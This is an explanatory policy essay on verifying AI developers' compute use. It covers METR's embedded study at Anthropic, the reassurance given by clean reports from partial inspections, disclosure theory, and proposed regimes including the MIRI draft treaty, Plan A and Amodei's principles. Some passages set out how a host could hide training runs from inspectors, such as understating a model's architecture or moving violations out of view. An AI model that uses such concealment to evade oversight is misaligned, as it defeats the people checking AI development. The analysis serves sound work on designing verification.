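Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. About two and a half full-time staff worked on the study and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the study was separate from the embedded programme and began earlier. Anthropic gave METR measurements of pretraining (the stage in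 which a model first learns from a large dataset), reinforcement learning, and the computing power used for training in each area. This information comes from METR's own summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate. It was also confident that the company had not achieved this by growing its training compute faster than before, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. According to the same article, Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. An embedded evaluator can therefore learn about runs that outsiders might not hear of for months, and can ask the people involved what each one was for, which a power meter or network tap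 cannot reveal.

But the conclusion about training compute depended on figures from Anthropic. If the company had left out a large run, METR would have underestimated the compute used, and more computing power might have explained some of the progress after all. The interviews reduced this risk somewhat, since many employees would have had to keep the secret, but they could not rule out a run that only a few people knew about, or one on chips that the company had not mentioned.

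No evaluator is known to have accounted for all of an AI company's chips or all of its training runs. METR designed its study to find out how fast the models were improving and why, rather than to provide a full accounting. A reasonable estimate of the main uses of computing power was enough to answer those questions.

A full account would have to cover all the computing power the company uses. Suppose a company had ten sites like the example site, with a combined capacity of 10²⁷ FLOP a month. If it gave an evaluator accurate records of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training and inference for one month, the missing 10²⁶ FLOP would be ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Detecting this gap would require an independent list of the company's chips, including those it rents from cloud companies, and evidence of when they were idle.

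Withholding the architecture makes even the declared runs harder to check. If an evaluator knows that a run used 20 trillion tokens but does not know the size of the model, the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token leaves the total uncertain:

- with 100 billion weights in use, the run needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about three and a half days at the example site;
- with 400 billion, it needs 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two weeks.

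A dishonest host could train the smaller model, report that the run had taken two weeks, and use the other ten days for something else. The hidden work could amount to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An evaluator who knew the architecture would see that the declared run was too small to take two weeks. Replay would also expose the lie, but it requires the exact model, including its architecture. An evaluator who didn't know the architecture would need a separate measurement of the computation, for example from power sensors.

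Anthropic could let METR check the declared chip-hours without revealing the architecture. A sealed replay facility like the one Cankaya proposed could rerun parts of the training and report only whether those chip-hours were reasonable. For a single disputed run, it might be quicker to use Anthropic's offer to share architecture in important cases.

Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they learn about computing power. When METR studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could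 and could not discuss. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he thought that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would have shown other companies how to do the same, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

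The subject of an assessment seems to affect how much a company redacts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Questions about how a company improves its models are much closer to its trade secrets, and a complete account of its training runs would be closer still. Evaluators could reduce the conflict with secrecy by agreeing beforehand to publish only a very limited result, such as whether the declared work filled at least 95% of the company's capacity. This would not reveal the number of chips or what any run was for.

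### Objections to the arrangement

Some critics think METR's team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. Six people, Krell argued, would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents and would inevitably leave some unread. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than none and suggested treating it as a pilot. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it without these reservations as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison with banks is imperfect.

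In compute accounting, a team's access to records matters more than its size. Computers can add up millions of chip-hours, so six people with a full list of chips and jobs could find a large gap that sixty people without the list could not. Confirming that the list was accurate would take more people, especially if the chips were spread over many sites.

Another objection is that companies choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Payment can make the problem worse. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, and that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or own shares in it.

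METR is in a stronger financial position. It took no payment from Anthropic for studying the company's research, apart from free use of its models, and in August 2026 it reported having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on the companies for access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted their report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

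The evaluators reported this themselves, which makes it good evidence that dependence on access affects them. Evaluators do still sometimes disagree with companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

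Evaluators also rely on employees, who may be afraid to speak, and the agreements only partly address this. METR wants private interviews, and more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it makes a whistleblower's account much less useful when the company holds the only other evidence. Even then, an employee who knew about an undeclared training run could tell evaluators where to look.

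Evaluators disagree about whether they should verify companies' claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature because companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have evaluators investigate the important questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could judge both the companies and the evaluators.

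Cotra's objection is weaker for claims about computing power, which can be much more exact. A company could state that none of its training runs in the past three months used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An evaluator with a verified list of chips and complete records of what they ran could test that statement without having to judge how dangerous the resulting models were.

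## How far a clean report from partial access should reassure

Few evaluators have a verified list of a company's chips and complete records of what they ran. More often, an inspector sees part of what a host has, finds no violation there and writes a clean report. This sounds better than no inspection at all, but there is a serious argument that it can leave the public worse informed:

1. Readers take "nothing found" to mean "nothing there".
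2. The host influences what the inspector sees, so any violation is likely to be in the part that nobody examined.
3. People who feel reassured stop pressing for fuller access, so nobody corrects the mistake.

Researchers have tested all three claims, though mostly in fields other than AI.

### How readers understand a clean report

A clean report from partial access is much like what accountants call limited assurance. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains how this differs from reasonable assurance, for which accountants collect enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as that a company's figures are fairly stated. For limited assurance, they collect less evidence and state only a negative conclusion, that nothing they saw suggests the figures are wrong.

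Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, found that readers could tell the two kinds of report apart only if the report itself contrasted them by explaining how much evidence each requires and how much assurance each gives.

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed a fictional company's statement about its water use, with an auditor's report attached, to 110 experienced auditors and a similar number of MBA students, who stood in for ordinary readers. Some reports gave reasonable assurance, while others gave limited assurance and explained that the work had been much narrower. The students trusted the statement less when the assurance was limited, but they still trusted it more than the auditors did. When the assurance was reasonable, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

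These students made too little allowance for the weaker check, though they did not assume that finding nothing meant there was nothing to find. Readers outside a laboratory may do worse, because the participants had to answer questions about the type of assurance correctly before they could continue. But people may be more suspicious of an AI company than of a manufacturer's water figures. Limited assurance also mainly reflects how hard the auditor looked, whereas partial access restricts where an inspector can look. Neither experiment tested whether readers allow for rooms that the inspector never entered.

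### How a host affects what the inspector reports

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire and pay private auditors, who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, in which independent technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

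The factories chose and paid the auditors who wrote these reports. AI companies also choose their evaluators, but the 29% figure is not a forecast for AI. METR takes no payment for some of its work and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, whereas the Gujarat auditors competed on price and had little oversight.

A host can also mislead an honest inspector without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that treats one part of a company as the whole. A company has many models besides its main product, including internal research models and versions made for particular customers. An auditor may correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere. Auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to examine, which in a data centre is likely to be the best-documented work. A correct finding can also go out of date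 within days if the company changes the software around a model.

### Whether reassurance weakens demand for more

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked voters, activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary efforts by companies and asked again. Hearing about even modest efforts reduced support for the laws in all three groups, especially if the whole industry took part.

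In an article about the research, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of the political contest that would follow. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company made a weak commitment, such as using 30% recycled plastic, and 4% when every company made a strong one. Companies could therefore remove most of the pressure for a law by acting together, even if each did little.

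The White House accord on AI has some of the same features, because most of the leading American companies signed it and it did not specify how much access evaluators should get. These experiments tested companies' promises rather than inspectors' reports, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of inspections. An inspection can uncover something alarming, which a promise cannot, and even a clean report may draw attention to a problem people had not considered. Still, the experiments make it plausible that shallow inspections across a whole industry would reduce the demand for deeper ones.

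### The chance of a violation after a clean report

How misleading a clean report is depends on how much it should change a reader's mind. That can be calculated from three numbers:

- *v* is the chance, judged before the inspection, that the host is breaking the rules;
- *c* is the share of possible violations that are within the inspector's view;
- *d* is the chance that the inspector detects a violation that is within view.

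The inspector catches a violating host with probability *cd*, so the host gets a clean report with probability 1 − *cd*. If there are no false alarms, an honest host always gets one. The chance that a host with a clean report is violating the rules is therefore

*v*(1 − *cd*) ÷ (1 − *vcd*).

Suppose *v* is 20%, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.9. Out of 1,000 such hosts, 200 are violating the rules. The inspectors can see 100 of the violations and detect 90 of them. The other 110 violating hosts get clean reports, as do the 800 honest hosts, so the chance that a host with a clean report is violating the rules is 110 in 910, or about 12%.

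Now suppose that hosts know where the inspectors will look and move nine out of ten visible violations elsewhere. This reduces *c* to 0.05. The inspectors detect only nine violations, and the chance of a violation after a clean report is 191 in 991, or about 19%, barely lower than the 20% before the inspection.

| Situation | *c* | *d* | Violators caught, of 200 | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
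|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | – | 0 | 20% |
| Hosts move violations out of view | 0.05 | 0.9 | 9 | 19% |
| Half of violations in view | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 | 12% |
| Half in view, perfect detection | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 11% |
| Nine-tenths in view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 162 | 5% |
| All in view | 1 | 0.9 | 180 | 2% |

Better instruments hardly help if the inspector can see only half of the possible violations. Perfect detection within that half lowers the chance of a violation after a clean report from 12% to 11%, while letting the inspector see the other half with the existing instruments lowers it to 2%.

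The table also shows when the argument about false reassurance holds. The last column gives the most trust a clean report can justify, but a careless reader may assume that the inspector saw everything and put the chance of a violation at 2%. If the true figure is 12%, inspections have caught 90 violators and the public wrongly trusts 110. That might be worthwhile if nobody was going to act on a 20% suspicion anyway. If the true figure is 19%, inspections have caught only nine and the public wrongly trusts 191, so it would probably have been better off with its original suspicion.

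Readers who start with different suspicions will still disagree after the same report. With *c* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9, someone who thought a violation was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 35%, and someone who started at 5% should lower it to about 3%. Inspectors would therefore do better to publish their estimates of *c* and *d* than a verdict on how likely a violation is. False alarms matter little to this calculation, because they cancel out if equally common at honest and dishonest hosts.

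The hardest number to estimate is *c*, which can be much lower than the share of the building that the inspector visited. If an inspector examined 90,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips but the host chose which 10,000 to leave out, *c* could be close to zero.

*c* also depends on the question. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that the lowest would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next at least $1 million. They say neither would detect undisclosed training runs, so *c* is zero for that question, and a 20% suspicion of such runs should stay at 20% however careful the audit was. The third level, at perhaps several million dollars a year, is the first at which auditors could use compute accounting to conclude that there were no secret runs above an agreed size.

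### What withheld evidence implies

So far, the calculation has ignored that the host chose what to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace is cheap to own. A sensible buyer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a buyer should assume the worst about a seller who could prove a product's quality but stays silent. Suppose that hosts cannot account for some share of their computing, anywhere from 0% to 10%, with every figure equally likely. Each host can prove its figure or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all of them stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 5%, so every host with a lower figure would gain by proving it. Readers would then assume that the silent hosts were between 5% and 10%, or 7.5% on average, so hosts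 below 7.5% would come forward too. This continues until only hosts at 10% have no reason to speak, so readers can assume that a silent host's figure is 10%.

The result is weaker if disclosure exposes legitimate secrets. Suppose that proving its figure harms a host as much as looking two percentage points worse would. A host at 6% then gains nothing by disclosing, because it ends up as badly off as if readers thought its figure was 8%. Readers would assume the same 8% if it stayed silent, since that is the average for silent hosts, whose figures now range from 6% to 10%. If the harm equals five points, no host gains by disclosing, and readers can assume only the overall average of 5% for a silent host, as they did to begin with.

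Readers also have to know that the host has the evidence. A host may have lost its logs for March, or it may falsely claim that it did. An agreement can remove this excuse by requiring hosts to keep their logs and hand over hash commitments from the first day.

Even when the theory applies, people may not follow it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experimental game in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. The theory predicts that only the worst news will stay hidden, but the first player usually revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public gets little such feedback about AI companies, since a well-hidden training run may never come to light.

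To interpret a refusal, an inspector needs to know how often honest hosts refuse access. Suppose again that 20% of hosts are violating the rules, and that all of them refuse access to the place where the evidence is. If only 10% of honest hosts refuse similar requests, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 20% to 71%. If half of them refuse, it rises to 33%, and if 90% refuse, it rises only to 22%. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspectors was hard to interpret for this reason, since he also had his regime's security to protect. Offering a sealed replay facility would make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, because fewer honest hosts would need to refuse.

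### Making a clean report worth more

The most direct remedy is to let the inspector choose the places and times. With *v* at 20% and *d* at 0.9, clean reports from three visits to the same half of a site leave an 11% chance of a violation. If the inspector instead picks a half at random for each visit, and the host cannot predict the choice or move the violation, the chance falls to 4%. However, short notice gives the host less time to conceal unrelated secrets and may interrupt customers' work.

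The inspector's incentives also matter. In half of the Gujarat plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The auditors knew there was a 20% chance that someone would repeat their measurements unannounced, and in the second year their pay depended on accuracy. These changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

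Copying this arrangement for AI would require someone other than the host to pay a fee that covers the real cost of the work. Random assignment would also be difficult while few organisations have the necessary expertise, and each additional evaluator adds to the risk of leaks.

Another remedy is a published log of every request for access, with the host's answer and reasons. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor did not examine and whether that was because the company denied access. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access at Anthropic. A full log would go further, but even the name of a project or building can be secret, so the inspector could publish the number and type of refusals and give the details to a regulator. Inspectors might also make needless requests to embarrass a host, or avoid difficult requests for fear of losing all access. To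 discourage such avoidance, the log should include requests the inspector dropped during negotiations.

The wording of the report can then keep "not examined" apart from "examined and not found". If the example site had ten halls of 10,000 chips each, a report might contain entries like these:

| Status | Possible wording | What the reader can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, nothing found | We replayed 3,200 random records from Halls 1 to 5, and all of them matched. | Widespread false records in those halls |
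| Examined, unresolved | Power use in Hall 3 did not fit the declared work on four days, and we could not find out why. | Nothing yet |
| Not examined, not requested | We did not have time to visit Halls 6 to 9. | Nothing |
| Not examined, access refused | We asked to enter Hall 10 on 4 May. The host refused, citing a customer's privacy. | Nothing, and the refusal may be evidence |

A report like this is longer and less satisfying than a single verdict, and journalists may quote only the first line. Financial auditors have a rule that deals with part of this problem. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), an auditor who lacks evidence on a limited matter approves the accounts "except for" that matter's possible effects. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must give no opinion on them and may not state that they "have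 been audited". The auditor also may not approve individual items in the same report, because that would contradict the refusal to give an opinion on the whole.

AI inspectors should not copy the ban on separate findings, because a replay of five halls gives useful information even when five others are closed. But they could follow the same principle in the headline and summary by giving no overall verdict when the unexamined part is large enough to hide a serious violation.

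Under the same standard, if a company's managers restrict an audit that is already under way, the auditor asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor informs the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap is serious, the auditor withdraws where the law allows, or else gives no opinion and explains why.

Brundage and colleagues cite the international version of this standard as a precedent for drawing adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals. The Irish version is milder. Under it, auditors give an adverse opinion only when they have enough evidence that the accounts are wrong, and missing evidence is a reason to withhold approval. The milder rule suits hosts with real secrets. If half of honest hosts refuse access, an automatic penalty for refusing would punish two honest hosts for every violator.

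Withholding approval works only if the host needs it. In Gujarat, the authorities can close a plant that fails to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity. An AI company that voluntarily lets evaluators in may lose little if they leave, so a law, treaty or contract has to specify the consequences. Strict terms could also deter some hosts from taking part, unless participation is compulsory.

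### What partial inspection can still achieve

Supporters of partial inspection can reply that, besides finding violations, it serves to deter them and to let honest parties demonstrate their compliance, two purposes that Harack and colleagues list. The calculation above leaves out deterrence because it treats the number of violators as fixed. If the prospect of inspection persuades half of them to stop, *v* falls from 20% to 10%, and a clean report with half of violations in view then lowers the chance of a violation to about 6%.

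The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for this. Plants with the reformed audits reduced their pollution, the dirtiest ones most. The regulator also punished those plants most severely, so the effect may depend on penalties that AI evaluators cannot impose. The effect also depends on the host being unsure what the inspector will see. A host that faces a 45% chance of being caught may decide against a violation, but the chance falls to 4.5% if it has moved its secret training out of view. Hiding training can also slow it down, by between 28% and 69% with the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

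Inspectors also learn from partial access what to ask for. METR and Redwood Research had already read some of OpenAI's transcripts, so they noticed that the transcripts were incomplete. An inspector who has never seen a company's job logs will find it hard to tell a complete set from an edited one, or to request the missing part precisely.

Whether limited access leads to fuller access is less certain. India blocked some American export checks until 2003, then opened every site the agents asked to see, whereas China's arrangement with the United States continued to limit visits. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more ambitious agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But both governments wanted an agreement. If an AI company grants access mainly because of public pressure, a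 clean report may remove its reason to grant more.

An agreement can reduce this risk by setting the dates and terms of later stages at the start, while the pressure is still strong. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. The same clause could also make a clean report expire if the host misses the date for the next stage of access.

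## Proposed rules for monitoring training runs

An agreement must define which work it covers before it can set dates for later stages of access. Many laws and proposals use a compute threshold, a total number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, get permission for it or abandon it. Developers can estimate this total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, but nobody can reliably predict the finished model's capabilities.

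The highest threshold now in force or under discussion is 10,000 times the lowest. The lowest is in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). The highest is in SB 53, a California AI safety law. The table shows how long the example site would take to reach each threshold, and how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take at the same speed per chip.

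| Threshold | What happens there | Example site | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | 4 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban begins in the MIRI draft | 7 hours | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk | 3 days | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53 applies | 29 days | 500 years |

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The research group Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030 if current trends continue. An agency that can follow 30 training runs closely may not be able to follow 200.

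### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Companies had already released models above the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The researchers chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

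The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Inside the facilities, inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. In approved runs, they would also check that the developer used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

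Inspectors' access to declared sites would narrow over time. They would begin with continuous physical access to the chips, which reliable checks probably require today, and visit less often once engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. At other sites, inspectors could demand challenge inspections to look for hidden chips. If a state or private project defied the coalition, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the project.

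With such a low limit, inspectors would need fast and nearly complete measurements. At full capacity, the example site would finish a forbidden run in seven hours, so a power meter that takes a day of readings to detect a well-disguised run might detect it only after it had finished. Compute accounting would also have to cover more than 99% of the site's monthly capacity, because 1% is enough for a forbidden run.

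Scher and colleagues do not think governments are ready to sign. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows, which they say is closer to how arms control agreements have developed.

### Plan A and its monitored data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes letting large training runs continue under supervision. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, which forecasts AI development, recommends the policies in the scenario, called Plan A, but does not predict that governments will adopt them. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises the timetable as rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause in the mid-2030s for safety research once models match human geniuses.

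Plan A's monitoring starts with the chips, whatever the size of the run. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the main rules:

- Chip factories, buyers and data centres must register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell chips.
- A data centre that trains models must enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database.
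- Someone must be able to prove that the data centre is running the code it claims to run.
- Eventually, software in the chips will let either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

Under Plan A's preferred version, nearly all AI research would also be public, including algorithms and code, while model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres. A more limited version would put researchers and computers inside a guarded area where American and Chinese auditors could check them, and little besides partly redacted reports could leave. Both versions would give inspectors broad access from the start, so Plan A relies less than the MIRI draft on suspicion as grounds for access.

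In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the two countries would track 98.5% of chips, but the rest could still do a lot of computing. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by how many H100s would match them) worldwide at the start of 2029, so 3 million would go untracked. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000. At the example site's speed per chip, these could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

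The AI Futures Project considers this tolerable because a covert project with such a small share of the world's chips would progress much more slowly than the declared ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A small share is reassuring if the danger is that a covert project will overtake the declared ones, but much less so if some fixed amount of computing is enough to build a catastrophic system.

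The 98.5% figure would also be hard to confirm at first, because outsiders do not know how many chips there are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only that this was within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The gap between the two estimates is as large as 18 example sites, though some of it may reflect different dates and methods. Factory records would help more with new chips than with those already sold.

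### Amodei's outline for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally or release one, and they disclose serious incidents.
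2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. The regulator can stop training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities.

The outline would let the government block training inside the company, which goes further than Amodei's proposal of June 2026. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the June proposal required outside testing of models above a compute threshold and let the government block unsafe releases. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process,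 so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

The five principles do not include a register of chips, so embedded evaluators would still depend on the company's records to find out what the chips had done. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could write one that technically complied with the law but revealed little.

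Anthropic's claim that it recently postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January shows how hard such delays are to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The article still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had disclosed in an investor filing a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. If Anthropic had given a regulator a hash commitment to its training schedule beforehand, the regulator could later have checked the original date without learning it in advance.

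The waiting period is also hard for inspectors to verify, because it restricts what inference may be used for, and replay often cannot establish that. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as such research. Evaluators who know the projects could judge doubtful cases better than a device on a cable.

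Even a waiting period that everyone obeyed might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. These figures depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

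The table compares the three proposals.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers monitoring | A run above 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Making, buying or hosting AI chips | Training or using a new frontier model |
| Record before a run | Application for approval | Registration of chips and site | Risk assessment |
| Record during and after it | Monitoring of chips and methods | Proof of the code, public entry on the run's size | Test results, serious incidents |
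| Who sees the records | Coalition authorities | Both governments and, for most research, the public | Regulators and evaluators, with serious incidents made public |
| What widens access | Search for hidden chips | Little, since access starts broad | Little, since access starts broad |
| What can follow a refusal | Sanctions, then disruption | Either government halts the chips | Regulator blocks the model if it finds the risk unacceptable |
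| Can outsiders check the use of chips? | Yes, if the instruments work | Yes, if the instruments work | Mainly through company records |

### What governments can already demand

The European Union has the strongest existing powers over large models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP in training a model, or of learning that it will. The developer's technical documents must state how much computation the training used and how long it took. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, request its source code and restrict its sale. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation.

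These powers let officials examine a model, but the FLOP total comes from the developer. An official who knew the model's size and the amount of training data could estimate the total and check whether the developer's figure was plausible. That would expose a careless understatement, but not a second run that the developer had left out, because the Commission has no list of chips to compare with the documents.

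American state laws depend even more on what companies report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that these test whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor can therefore check a promise about computing power only if the framework contains one. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a framework for the Californian law separate from its existing policy, which suggests that a legal filing may not be the best guide to how a company makes decisions.

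Congress could add stronger powers. The draft federal bill that Transformer describes would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. To use this power, the government would need to learn of the model in time. Stanton described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November 2026, though control of Congress was about to change.

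American export controls depend on who uses the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. It closes a gap that let Chinese developers rent abroad the chips they could not import. ServerNews reports an estimate that such rentals gave them the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

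Data-centre operators have to know their customers to obey export rules. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Mondaq published legal advice, written before the new rule, that operators should find out which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. But an operator who asks about purposes has only the customer's answer to rely on. ChinaTalk recommends identity checks on cloud customers because the American government otherwise cannot tell how China uses rented chips. These checks would reveal who rented the chips, but not whether the customer was training a model.

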